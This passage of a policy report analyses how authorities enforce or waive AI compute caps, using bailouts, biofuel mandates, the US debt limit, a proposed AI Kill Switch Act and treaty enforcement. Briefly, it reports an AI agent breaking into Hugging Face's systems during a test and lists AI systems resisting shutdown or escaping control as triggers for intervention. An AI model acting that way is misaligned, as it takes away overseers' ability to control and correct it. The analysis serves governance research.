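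This requires equipment that developers can put to other uses if they learn of a halt early, but not if they learn of it late. If they can repurpose chips equally well either way, late intervention was never much of a threat, and bringing the test forward changes little. Long construction times make it plausible that buildings and power connections are hard to repurpose late, but this is less plausible for chips. The proof also relies on a large number of local governments, whereas there are few frontier developers. The safest way to avoid the problem is to set the first cap at a level the authorities are willing to enforce the first time someone exceeds it.

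### Swedish municipalities that expected a rescue

Sweden's central government made 1,408 discretionary payments to local governments between 1979 and 1992, according to Pettersson-Lidbom (2010) in *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint*. That was enough for about one in three of the country's nearly 300 municipalities to receive one each year. Any municipality could see from its own history and its neighbours' that help was available.

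Comparing the debts of municipalities that were rescued with the debts of those that were not would be a misleading test of whether expecting a rescue leads to debt, because debt can also lead to a rescue. Researchers need something that changes a municipality's expectations without otherwise affecting its finances. Earlier work on the same Swedish payments used past rescues of the municipality itself and of others for this purpose.

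Pettersson-Lidbom estimates that Swedish municipalities increased their debt by more than 20% on average when they went from a hard budget constraint, where they could not count on extra money, to a soft one, where they could. This is strong evidence that expected relief changes what people do. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere, and a municipality's past rescues may reflect lasting problems that would have kept it in debt anyway. The municipalities still limited their borrowing, perhaps because they could not be sure of the next payment or disliked depending on it.

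### The price of a biofuel credit

The market price of biofuel credits reflects expectations about American fuel policy. A 2007 law requires refiners and fuel importers to ensure that the country's fuel contains a certain amount of biofuel, such as ethanol made from maize. The required total was to rise from 9 billion gallons in 2008 to 36 billion in 2022, according to *The Biofuels Blueprint* (Gerveni, Hubbs and colleagues, 2026). Refiners prove compliance by submitting credits, which they earn by blending biofuel or buy from others.

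Since refiners can save some credits for the following year, a credit's price depends on how strict they expect that year's mandate to be. Suppose a credit will be worth $1.50 if the EPA keeps the mandate and 20 cents if it relaxes it. If traders think the two are equally likely, they will pay about 85 cents.

In 2013 the mandate was about to require more ethanol than refiners could easily sell, because most American petrol contained no more than 10% ethanol. Credits for ordinary ethanol had averaged 7 cents before that year, and by July they cost about $1.45. The EPA then began to back away from the mandate. Lade, Lin Lawell and Smith (2018), in *Policy Shocks and Market-Based Regulations*, measured how much each step reduced the value of the credits the industry owed for 2013.

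| 2013 | What happened | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|
| August | The EPA kept the 2013 mandate but said it would probably have to adjust the next one | nearly $7 billion |
| October | Reuters reported on a leaked draft of the cuts | about $0.3 billion |
| November | The EPA formally proposed the cuts | about $0.7 billion |

They used the prices of ethanol, soybean oil and crude oil to predict each day's change in credit prices, and attributed the difference between the actual and predicted changes to the announcement. This works only if nothing else important happened to the credit market at the same time. After the August announcement, credit prices fell by almost half in three days. Although the announcement only hinted at a change and left everyone's legal obligations the same, it caused losses about ten times as large as the formal proposal did, because traders had largely expected the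 proposal by the time it came.

Shares of companies that made biodiesel and other advanced biofuels fell too, while those of companies that mainly made maize ethanol did not fall significantly. Lade and colleagues argue that the announcements weakened the incentive to invest in the newer fuels the law was supposed to bring about. They did not measure investment, so their study shows a sudden change in expectations but only suggests how companies responded.

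By 2022 the mandate had reached just over 20 billion gallons, little more than half of what Congress had planned. Most of the shortfall was in cellulosic fuels, made from wood, grasses and inedible parts of plants. The law allows the EPA to lower the cellulosic target to match expected production. This spares refiners from having to buy fuel that does not exist, but it also means nobody pays a penalty if the industry builds too few plants. The main obstacle was probably the technology, which barely existed on an industrial scale when Congress set the targets. A company that had mastered it would have had valuable credits to sell.

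### Exemptions for small refineries

The same law offers relief to individual refineries that process no more than 75,000 barrels of oil a day. At first it exempted all of them. Since 2013, each has had to apply every year and show that the mandate causes it disproportionate economic hardship, according to EPA's *RFS Small Refinery Exemptions*. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *EPA refinery exemptions reduced renewable fuel blending requirements in 2018* reports that the EPA approved fewer than ten applications a year for 2013 to 2015, nearly 20 for 2016 and more than 30 soon afterwards.

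The EPA then became much stricter. When it considered applications for 2019 to 2021, it started from the view that small refineries suffered no disproportionate hardship. *Renewable Fuel Standard* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the EPA could not be sure its decisions rested on valid information and that it routinely missed its deadlines.

In August 2025 the EPA changed course again and ruled on 175 applications, some for years as far back as 2016. It granted 63 in full and 77 by half, which released refineries from handing in 5.34 billion credits (EPA, 2025). Counting each half exemption as 50%, the average applicant was excused from 58% of its obligation. All 29 applications for 2019 succeeded at least in part, so refineries that had kept asking for relief through the strict years eventually got it.

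A year later the EPA ruled on 34 applications for 2025. It granted full relief to 18 and half relief to 11, so average relief rose to 69%. The exemptions covered 1.76 billion credits, although the agency had predicted 990 million based on the average of the previous three years. The agency attributes the difference to changes in refineries' finances and to more refineries applying (EPA, 2026).

One would expect more applications after a year of generous decisions. But credits had also become expensive, at up to $2.50 for ordinary ethanol in July 2026, so refineries had more to gain from an exemption and a better case for claiming hardship. The numbers are consistent with either explanation.

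Credit prices again moved before the decision, falling to $1.75 in August as traders began to expect exemptions worth about 1.8 billion credits instead of 1.3 billion, according to BIC Magazine's *EPA delays biofuel compliance deadline for oil refiners*. BIC Magazine's *EPA grants 1.76 billion biofuel exemptions, weighs shifting obligations to larger refiners* reports that the price rose to $2.07 when the EPA announced almost exactly that amount on 31 August. The price probably rose because the agency also promised to make other refiners take over the waived obligations.

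That promise reversed an earlier one. The EPA had already passed on part of the exemptions it predicted and had said it would not adjust the amount later, according to Mondaq's *EPA Issues Decisions On Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026). Refiners without exemptions may now have to hand in another 770 million credits, which would cost them about $1.5 billion at $2 each. The agency published its formal proposal in October and took comments until 4 December.

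Shifting the burden in this way protects the total, but it makes those who comply do more to make up for those who do not, and gives them a reason to oppose exemptions. If a compute cap limited the whole industry's computing power, and a waiver for one developer reduced what the others could use, a developer asking for relief would have to deal with legal opposition from its rivals as well as persuade the regulator.

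### Rules that fall into disuse

In many countries, authorities may lose the power to enforce a law if they ignore it for long enough. Ben-Shahar (1999) discusses this doctrine, called desuetude, in *Rights Eroding by Past Breach*. American courts have rejected it. In 1953 a federal appeals court held that a law in the District of Columbia had lapsed because nobody had enforced it for 78 years, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision.

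If a US president ignored a compute cap for ten years, the cap would still be law, and the next president could enforce it. But after ten years of building without regard to the cap, enforcement would be very costly. Courts might also hesitate to punish companies for conduct that an official had told them was lawful. The Justice Department's letters offered TikTok's partners this defence.

Other areas of law suggest how authorities can prevent this. Patent owners may lose the right to stop an infringer if they stand by while it invests, but they can protect that right by objecting, even without suing. Someone who openly occupies another person's land for many years may become its owner, but not if the owner gave permission. Similarly, a regulator that is not ready to enforce a cap could state publicly that a training run breaks it, or grant a written exemption with an end date. Either step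 would make it harder for developers to argue that they took the regulator's silence for consent.

The risk of losing a right can also make its owner defend it more vigorously. In Ben-Shahar's example, a seller owes a buyer goods worth 100 in each of two years, and a lawsuit costs each side 30. If the buyer keeps the same rights even when she accepts less than she is owed, the seller delivers only 70 each year, because she would gain nothing by suing over the missing 30.

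Now suppose that whatever she accepts in the first year becomes all she is entitled to in the second. If she accepted 70, she could expect only 40 the next year, for a total of 110. If she sued, she would get 100 and then 70, or 140 after her costs of 30. To avoid a lawsuit, the seller therefore has to deliver 85 in the first year and 55 in the second, which is the same total of 140 as under the other rule.

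Ben-Shahar starts from this result and shows that it fails if, for example, the rule on erosion changes the cost of enforcement. The result also assumes that whoever decides whether to enforce will bear the later loss. An official about to leave office may not care about the second year. Such an official would accept 70 in the first year and leave a successor with 40, so the public would get 110 instead of 140.

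### Learning from a short record

AI developers have much less evidence for predicting whether they will get relief than Swedish municipalities or American refineries do, because the cases closest to a compute cap concern other kinds of limit, and different officials decided them under different laws.

When there have been few cases, each new decision changes the waiver rate more. If an authority has waived a limit in 40 out of 100 cases, one more waiver raises the rate from 40% to just under 41%. If it has done so in two out of five, one more raises the rate to 50%. A developer that wants relief therefore has good reason to make sure the first request is sympathetic, such as one for a medical model slightly above the cap.

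But an early case becomes outdated sooner. In the first example, one waiver raised the chance of another to 0.69. If there is an even chance that a new official, about whom developers know nothing, will make the next decision, that chance falls to 0.53. The models also change, so officials who tolerated an oversized run when the risks seemed moderate might not tolerate the next one, which could be far more dangerous but would also be worth more to its developer and the economy. Developers may still be unsure what to expect even after several decisions.

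The heads of frontier AI companies meet ministers and officials directly, and may also learn in conversation, with no public record, whether the authorities mean to enforce a limit. In the biofuel market, outsiders could at least watch the price of credits, but nothing comparable exists for compute caps. A regulator might therefore not notice that developers had stopped believing in a cap until after those developers had ordered the chips.

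The small number of decisions also affects how officials behave. If they expect to make only one or two before the technology or the government changes, they have little to gain from enforcing a cap they would rather waive just to look strict. If they expect to make many, the first is the best time to bluff, and developers should be sceptical of early enforcement. If the lenient enforcer applies the cap 70% of the time in the early rounds, the first waiver of a compute cap would weaken it far more than the first enforcement would strengthen it. One enforcement lowers the chance of a later waiver from 0.38 to 0.34, while one waiver raises it to 0.57.

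## Brinkmanship when enforcement would hurt everyone

Even a regulator known for strictness may hesitate to use a penalty that would greatly harm the public. Suppose a developer releases an AI model without the tests the law requires, and a year later hospitals, companies and government agencies rely on it. The regulator wants the developer to switch off the model's riskiest features until it has tested them, but if the developer refuses, the only penalty the regulator can impose is to shut down the whole model.

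### A game of chicken

Game theorists call this situation chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, they crash, which is the worst outcome for both. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the developer's gain or loss and the second is the regulator's.

| | Regulator insists | Regulator backs down |
|---|---|---|
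| Developer complies | 0, 0 | 5, −2.5 |
| Developer holds out | −40, −20 | 10, −5 |

If both give way, they settle halfway. In each of the two stable outcomes, one side gives way and the other doesn't, so each side tries to convince the other that it will never give way. This is easier for the developer because its model is already in use and the developer only has to carry on. The regulator then loses 5 if it backs down and 20 if it orders a shutdown, so the developer can work out that the regulator will prefer to back down.

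### The threat that leaves something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling offered an answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Others will not believe a government that threatens to start a nuclear war on purpose over a limited dispute, but the government can take steps that make war through accident or miscalculation more likely. Schelling described the brink as a slope that gets steeper, on which people may slip without deciding to jump. Such a threat is believable because whoever makes it does not fully control what happens next.

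A regulator could create this kind of risk by leaving the shutdown decision partly to a court or an independent official. Kleit's bureau has a similar effect on carmakers, who cannot be sure anyone can overrule it.

Let r be the chance that holding out ends in a shutdown. A developer that gains G by holding out and loses D in a shutdown expects to gain

(1 − r) × G − r × D

It will therefore give in when

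r > G / (G + D)

The regulator loses H if it backs down and S if there is a shutdown. Standing firm costs it r × S on average, so it will run the risk only if

r < H / S

In the table, G is 10 and D is 40, so the developer gives in once the risk exceeds 20%. H is 5 and S is 20, so the regulator will accept a risk of up to 25%. The threat therefore works when the risk is between 20% and 25%.

If more hospitals and agencies come to depend on the model and S rises to 50, the regulator will accept a risk of only 10%. The developer still won't give in below 20%, so no level of risk works. With the other numbers unchanged, this happens whenever S is above 25.

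Wide use also gives the developer more to lose, but that may not be enough to make the threat work. If D doubles to 80, the developer gives in only when the risk reaches about 11%, which is still more than the regulator will accept when S is 50. A fine on top of the shutdown would add to D without adding to S. It would have to cost the developer more than 10 here, and a company that had just lost its main product might be unable to pay it.

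The regulator's condition is generous because it assumes that the limit survives if the standoff ends without a shutdown. If the developer could outlast the regulator and get its way, the regulator would lose H anyway and would have no reason to risk S as well. Brinkmanship would then require a danger that the regulator could not control at all.

The regulator also has to guess what the developer stands to gain. If holding out is worth 15 to the developer instead of 10, it will resist until the risk of a shutdown reaches 27%. A regulator that creates a 22% risk, expecting that to be enough, will then fail to get compliance and still face a 22% chance of a shutdown it doesn't want.

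### The US debt limit

American politicians have repeatedly taken this kind of risk with the federal debt limit, which caps how much the Treasury may borrow. Congress decides on spending and taxes separately, so the Treasury can be required to pay bills without being allowed to borrow the money for them. If it ran out of cash, the government would default. GAO's *Debt Limit* (2026) warns that a default could be devastating for households, financial institutions and the wider economy.

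Congress has always raised or suspended the debt limit in time. The Congressional Research Service's *The Debt Limit* (2025) counts 104 changes to the limit since the Second World War, 22 of them since 2001. The latest, in July 2025, raised it by $5 trillion to $41.1 trillion. *Debt Limit Suspensions* (2025), also from the Congressional Research Service, counts eight suspensions since 2013. After a suspension, the limit resumes at a level that covers what the government borrowed while it was suspended. A compute cap suspended on those terms would resume at the level of the largest training run during the suspension.

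Lawmakers have nevertheless won concessions by threatening to withhold relief. In 2011 John Boehner, the Republican Speaker of the House, insisted on tying any increase in the debt limit to spending cuts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Debt Limit Since 2011* (2022), the resulting law capped much of the government's annual spending for a decade and raised the limit in three steps by a total of $2.1 trillion. Congress later relaxed the spending caps.

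The 2023 confrontation ended in a similar bargain. Congress suspended the debt limit until January 2025, capped the same kind of spending for two years, withdrew some of the tax agency's funding and extended work requirements for food aid to people in their early fifties. The Congressional Budget Office's *CBO's Estimate of the Budgetary Effects of H.R. 3746* (2023) put the reduction in projected deficits at about $1.5 trillion over a decade. But *How Much Would the Fiscal Responsibility Act Save?*, from CRFB, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, counts only about $250 billion as direct savings. Most of the rest depends on later Congresses keeping spending at the lower level.

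Some of the other concessions did not reduce deficits. The Congressional Budget Office expected the changes to work requirements to raise spending by $2.1 billion, because the deal also exempted veterans, homeless people and some young adults. The office expected the cut to the tax agency's funding to reduce revenue by more than it reduced spending.

These confrontations had costs even though the government never defaulted. Investors demanded higher interest on Treasury securities due just after the money was expected to run out. The GAO estimates that eight impasses between 2011 and 2023 added $107 million to $161 million to borrowing costs in the first year after the securities were issued. That is tiny next to the sums under negotiation, but the estimate excludes any lasting loss of confidence. The Congressional Research Service cites research suggesting that the 2011 dispute slowed economic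 growth in the second half of that year. According to Reuters' *US government could face default risk as soon as July, analyst projects*, last-minute negotiations have also led the major credit agencies to lower the government's rating.

Investors have since learned to protect themselves. The GAO found that the 2011 and 2013 impasses disrupted short-term lending, but the effects were less evident in later ones. Some lenders now refuse to accept Treasury securities due the next day as collateral, and many firms have written plans for a default. Some investors buy the riskiest securities for the extra interest, perhaps because they expect Congress to settle in time.

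They have good reason to expect a settlement, since all 13 impasses over the US debt limit between 2011 and 2025 ended with an increase or a suspension. But this record cannot show that the danger was negligible. If each impasse had carried a 2% chance of default, the chance of getting through all 13 without one would still have been 77%.

That small chance is enough to win concessions because the debt limit takes effect unless Congress acts. Lawmakers whose votes are needed can withhold them until the last few days. Suppose a default would do 1,000 units of harm to the president's side and there is a 1% chance that the talks will fail. The expected harm is 10 units, so the president should be willing to make any concession that does less harm than that to remove the risk. The lawmakers making the demand face the same risk, so they have to want the concession badly or expect voters to blame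 the president for a default.

Another confrontation over the debt limit may be close. The debt subject to the limit was $40.62 trillion when *Congress now has 10 days to avoid the fourth shutdown* (Pringle, 2026) reported that it was growing by about $8 billion a day. At that rate, it would reach the limit in about two months. The Bipartisan Policy Center expects the debt to reach the limit in February or March and the Treasury's temporary measures to run out in October, according to *US Will Hit Debt Limit Again in Early 2027* (Rainey, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. In *Tax expert warns US midterms could set up 2027 debt limit standoff* (Hindustan Times), Andrew Lautz of the Tax Foundation suggests that they could demand the reversal of cuts to health coverage and food aid.

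If Congress does nothing about the debt limit, the government eventually defaults, so delay puts pressure on those who want relief from the limit. But unless the law made enforcement automatic, delay would help private developers who want relief from a compute cap, because they could go on training until a regulator acted.

The bargaining would also be between the state and companies rather than political parties. Officials might use a cap they did not expect to enforce to get something else of value, such as more safety testing. The government got early access to some of Anthropic's future models around the time it lifted its controls on Fable 5. But officials could also ask for favours unrelated to safety, and developers might rather grant them than use less compute. The debt limit has brought spending caps and new rules on food aid, but it has not stopped the debt from growing.

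The GAO wants Congress to replace the debt limit with a process that settles borrowing at the same time as spending and taxes. For compute, the nearest equivalent would be to decide, before a developer orders its chips, what it may train.

### Penalties between a warning and a shutdown

A regulator does not need to risk a shutdown if it has a smaller penalty it is willing to use. Suppose that if a model is slowed down, its developer loses 12 and the public loses 3. The regulator would rather accept the loss of 3 than back down and lose 5, provided the developer then complies. The developer would rather comply than lose 12 to gain 10. This threat is believable even if the public would lose 50 from a full shutdown.

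The AI Kill Switch Act, one of the bills introduced in Congress in July, provides for such a range of penalties. The bill, sponsored by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order anything from a slowdown to a full shutdown. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at cloud prices, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

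The text that Lieu posted, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated ten days before the bill's introduction. It would require companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off particular users and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of measures:

- slowing the model, limiting access to it or reducing its computing power
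- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities
- suspending it
- shutting it down
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version

The last measure could matter most in a game of chicken. If hospitals can switch to an earlier version within a day, a shutdown harms the public much less. In the example above, reducing S from 50 to 20 would make even the threat of a full shutdown workable again. The measure would not help if the earlier version had the same fault, or if the hospitals had never tested the switch.

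After a serious incident, the department could order a response "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of what happened. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and 60 days to go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. That would make it harder for the company to gain time by objecting.

The fines would be up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. A company that earns $500 million a year from a model takes in about $1.4 million a day, less than either maximum fine. A company that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the higher fine and keep 85% of that revenue. The department could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which would be harder to treat as a business expense.

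As written, the bill would not enforce a compute cap or a ban on releasing untested models. The department could use its emergency power only in response to an incident, such as a system resisting a shutdown, escaping its operator's control or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Incidents during structured testing do not count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore asks whether the bill would cover the breach that prompted it, in which an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face's systems. The breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model.

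The bill, H.R. 9917, was still before the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If it doesn't, he would have to reintroduce it, although he would then be part of the leadership of a Democratic majority.

Officials may also use a power too often if using it has few downsides. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), thinks officials are far more likely to misuse this power than to stop a cyberattack with it. He also expects companies to do only what the rules require, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety".

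His first objection is hard to separate from the bill's main advantage, because a threat is believable when officials can easily carry it out. But the alternative may be a less precise power. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5, it used a nationality rule that led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. An order to restrict one capability might have dealt with the flaw with much less disruption.

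One weakness of small penalties is that they take time. If a regulator starts with a slowdown and waits a month before each further step, the developer can use those months to sign up more customers, which would make the final step more harmful. The regulator can limit this by stopping new sign-ups at the first step.

### Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

States could also try to limit each other's AI development by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state racing towards a vastly more powerful AI would threaten its rivals' survival whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. If every state expects this, none has much to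 gain from starting such a project.

The threat of an attack on AI projects would act as an unwritten cap on AI development, and a decision not to attack would act as a waiver. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible attacks of increasing severity, from hacking and corrupting models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It suggests that a standoff based on such threats may arise by default, without any agreement.

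Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, before the feared system exists. The state making the threat therefore faces the regulator's problem on a larger scale. Suppose the racing state would gain 100 from success and lose 100 in a war. It will give up only if the chance of war exceeds 50%. If the other state would lose 80 from its rival's success and 100 in a war, it will accept a risk of up to 80%, so the threat works if the risk of war is between 50% and 80%. But if the other state doubts that superintelligence is near and puts its loss from the rival's success at only 20, it will accept a risk of no more than 20%, which is too low to make the racing state give up.

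Covert sabotage avoids this problem as a graduated penalty does. If the harm to the attacker from corrupting a training run is 5, sabotage is worthwhile even for the state that doubts the danger, and the racing state loses its prize without a war. Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal is therefore most convincing when hacking works and the victim does not retaliate strongly.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns, however, that this may not last, because better security and surveillance could make AI projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage. States could then threaten only missile strikes, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. Even hacking and sabotage could lead to military escalation, particularly if the victim mistook them for preparations for war.

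States also need to know what their rivals are doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* holds that the standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Even with good intelligence, there is no clear line between ordinary progress and a bid for dominance, so a state may attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one. Having a range of responses, from minor to severe, helps somewhat, because a state can answer weak evidence with a minor attack.

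The main reply to these objections is that racing would be worse. *Against racing to AGI* favours deterrence despite the danger of escalation, because mutual threats slow both sides down while a race speeds both up. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise expect that an all-out American project to build superintelligence would typically end in extreme escalation. But this reply gives no reason to prefer deterrence to an agreement that both sides could verify, because it compares deterrence only with a race.

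Deterrence also gives each state a reason to protect itself against the threatened attacks. A state that expects its rivals to be reluctant to launch missile strikes can secure its data centres against hacking and spread them over many sites. Its rivals can then stop it only by launching those strikes.

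## Treaties without a higher enforcer

States that fear each other's AI projects could agree to a common compute cap instead of threatening sabotage. But while a government can use its courts and police to enforce a national cap on companies, only other governments can enforce a treaty, and they have to decide whether punishing a violation is worth the trouble.

A waiver between states may therefore simply be silence after a violation. It may also be an exemption for a country that others want as a partner. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control most trade in nuclear technology, allowed civilian sales to India, although India had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The parties may also raise a limit to accommodate what a violator is already doing. Germany openly broke the arms limits of the Treaty of Versailles in March 1935, and three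 months later Britain agreed that the German navy could grow to 35% of the size of Britain's, far beyond what Versailles allowed. Finally, a state may withdraw, as North Korea did from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

### How soon others must find a violation

Without a higher enforcer, a cap lasts only if each state prefers complying to cheating. Suppose that two states each gain R per quarter while both comply. A state that cheats in secret gains T, which is more than R, until the other finds out after n quarters. The treaty then collapses and each gets P, which is less than R. Both value the next quarter at d times the present one. Complying for good is worth

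R / (1 − d)

while cheating is worth

T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d) + dⁿ × P / (1 − d)

Complying is at least as good when

dⁿ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is one half. If d is 0.9, a government would comply even if it expected detection to take six quarters, but not seven, because 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. A less patient government, with d at 0.8, would comply only if it expected detection within three quarters.

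Now suppose the other state forgives the violation half the time and, when it does, both go back to complying as before. The cheater can then expect 2 per quarter after detection instead of 1. The threshold rises to two thirds, and detection can take no more than three quarters.

Inspectors are unlikely to find violations on a fixed schedule. If they have the same chance h of finding one each quarter, the condition becomes

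h ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d × (R − P))

The table gives both versions for d = 0.9.

| Chance of forgiveness | Cheater's expected payoff after detection | Longest time to detection | Or lowest chance of detection per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 quarters | 11% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 quarters | 22% |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 1 quarter | 56% |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | even 1 quarter is too long | even 100% is too low |

Fairly weak inspection is enough if punishment is certain, but no inspection is good enough if forgiveness is nearly certain.

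The condition also assumes that the other state will still be able to punish. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It points out that states usually hold one another to account through repeated dealings, which requires later opportunities to respond. A decisive lead in AI could remove those opportunities. If cheating had a one-in-four chance of producing such a lead before anyone noticed, and the cheater then kept its 5 per quarter for good, the effect would be the same as forgiving half of all violations.

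### Why both sides may prefer to forgive

Punishing a violation also hurts the punisher. In the example, once the two states discover a breach, each gets 1 per quarter if they let the treaty collapse and 3 if they start again. The victim cannot undo the violation, so it has the same reason to relent as the government that finds houses on the flood plain.

Under the basic definition in Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin's *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), an agreement is proof against renegotiation if the parties would never all rather switch to another course that the agreement itself provides for. Permanent collapse fails this test because both states would rather go back to complying. A punishment passes if the punisher does better by carrying it out than by forgiving.

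For example, the cheater could stay under the cap for a while and let its victim exceed it. If this gives the cheater 0 per quarter and the victim 5, the victim has no reason to end the punishment early. With d at 0.9, a punishment lasting three quarters deters a violation that takes three quarters to find, and one lasting nine quarters deters a violation that takes six. If the punishment lasted more than ten quarters, the cheater would rather leave the treaty and take 1 per quarter. Inspectors would also have to watch the cheater closely enough to notice a new breach within a quarter.

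This penance is a poor fit for a compute cap, because the victim would carry out the training that the treaty is meant to prevent. It would be better for the cheater to give up something valuable that does not require a larger model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes surrendering AI hardware among the possible responses. If the victim could use the surrendered chips for permitted work, it would have a reason to insist on getting them.

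Scott Barrett applied the same reasoning to environmental treaties in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). If one country breaks a limit on emissions, the others can retaliate by polluting more, but they suffer from that pollution too. The more countries take part, the more a full retaliation would hurt them, so a treaty can often require either large cuts from a few countries or small cuts from many. A compute cap that depends mainly on the United States and China has the advantage of needing few participants.

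Some forgiveness is still useful because inspectors make mistakes. If a treaty collapsed at the first accusation, and there was a 5% chance of a false accusation each quarter, it would last five years on average even if nobody cheated. A limited penance would let the treaty survive such an error.

### After detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist, thought that arms-control experts paid too much attention to finding violations and too little to responding to them. In *After Detection—What?* (1961) he argued that a government thinking of cheating will consider how the other parties would respond, and may conclude that they would do very little. The violator can dispute the evidence, and the victim's leaders may be reluctant to admit that their treaty has failed or to ask voters to pay for rearmament.

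Research on AI treaties has a similar gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) deliberately leaves enforcement aside. It compares this with the division of work in nuclear non-proliferation, where the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the United Nations Security Council. The United States and China both have vetoes there. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the technical measures in eight proposals but also stops at detection, and lists the response to a violation among its open questions.

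Public opinion may not make up for the lack of a higher enforcer. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit.

### Does high compliance show that treaties work?

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes were more optimistic. In *On Compliance* (1993) they argued that states generally intend to keep their treaties, and that when they fall short, it is usually because the wording is unclear, they lack the means to comply, or the necessary changes take time. Sanctions are expensive and states seldom use them, so the Chayeses preferred regular reporting, help with compliance and ways of settling disputes. Their approach became known as the managerial school.

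George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that states may comply so often because most treaties require little of them. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it, which is close to the sense of "binding limit" used in this report. A deeper treaty brings larger gains but also a stronger temptation to cheat, so it needs more enforcement.

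The repeated game gives the same result. Suppose a shallow cap is worth 1.5 per quarter to a state that complies and 1.7 to one that cheats, and the payoff after a collapse is still 1. Detection can then take eleven quarters, instead of six, without making cheating worthwhile. The shallow cap would have the better record of compliance, but a complying state would gain only 0.5 per quarter over having no treaty, compared with 2 under the deeper cap.

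The managerial school can answer that punishment does not help a state that misunderstood a rule or could not carry it out. Both kinds of violation are likely under a compute cap. Two governments could honestly disagree about whether computing power used to generate training data counts towards the ceiling, and their experts might settle it by talking. Hiding a data centre, however, would be deliberate. The argument of Downs and colleagues seems more relevant to a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, because that treaty's ceiling is so far below the computing power developers want to use.

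### The EU's deficit limit

The European Union's limit on government deficits shows how members of a treaty treat one another's violations. A treaty between the United States and China would probably lack the EU's court and permanent executive, which would make it harder to enforce.

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 limited budget deficits to 3% of a country's annual output. The Stability and Growth Pact, which Germany had pressed for, added deadlines and fines in 1997. By 2003 both Germany and France were over the limit. The European Commission recommended moving both to the last stage before sanctions, but the decision belonged to the member states' finance ministers. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. With support from Italy and others, they denied the Commission's recommendations the necessary majority, and in November the ministers suspended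 both procedures.

The EU's Court of Justice annulled the suspension in July 2004, but held that it could not review the ministers' failure to adopt the recommendations, so the ministers did not have to take the next step. In 2005 the member states loosened the pact, partly by accepting more circumstances as excuses for a deficit, so the euro area's two largest economies got an easier rule after already obtaining an exemption.

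After the debt crisis that began in Greece, the EU made sanctions harder to block. From 2011, a fine that the Commission recommended for a euro country would take effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against it within ten days. The rule was tested in July 2016, when the ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. The two countries faced fines of up to 0.2% of annual output. But the Commission itself recommended cancelling the fines, which the new rule did nothing to prevent, and the ministers accepted this in August. Both countries had recently been through deep recessions, and fines would have added to the deficits they were supposed to punish.

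France again seemed to get special treatment. In May 2016, an interviewer asked Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the Commission, why it had given France more leeway, and he answered, "because it is France."

Martin Larch and Stefano Santacroce (2020), of the secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, the EU's advisory body on budgets, found that member states had met the EU's numerical budget rules only a little more than half the time since 1998. The 3% deficit limit still had some effect. In *Bunching at 3 Percent*, Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender (2018) of the International Monetary Fund compared actual deficits with an estimate of what they would have been without the limit. They found fewer large deficits but also fewer surpluses, because governments moved towards a 3% deficit from both sides. An unenforced ceiling on compute might likewise restrain the largest projects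 while encouraging smaller ones to grow.

In 2024 the EU kept the 3% deficit limit but gave each country its own spending path over four years, or up to seven if it promises reforms and investment. Fines now start at up to 0.05% of output and can build up every six months. Smaller fines should be easier to impose, just as slowing down an AI model is a more believable threat than switching it off.

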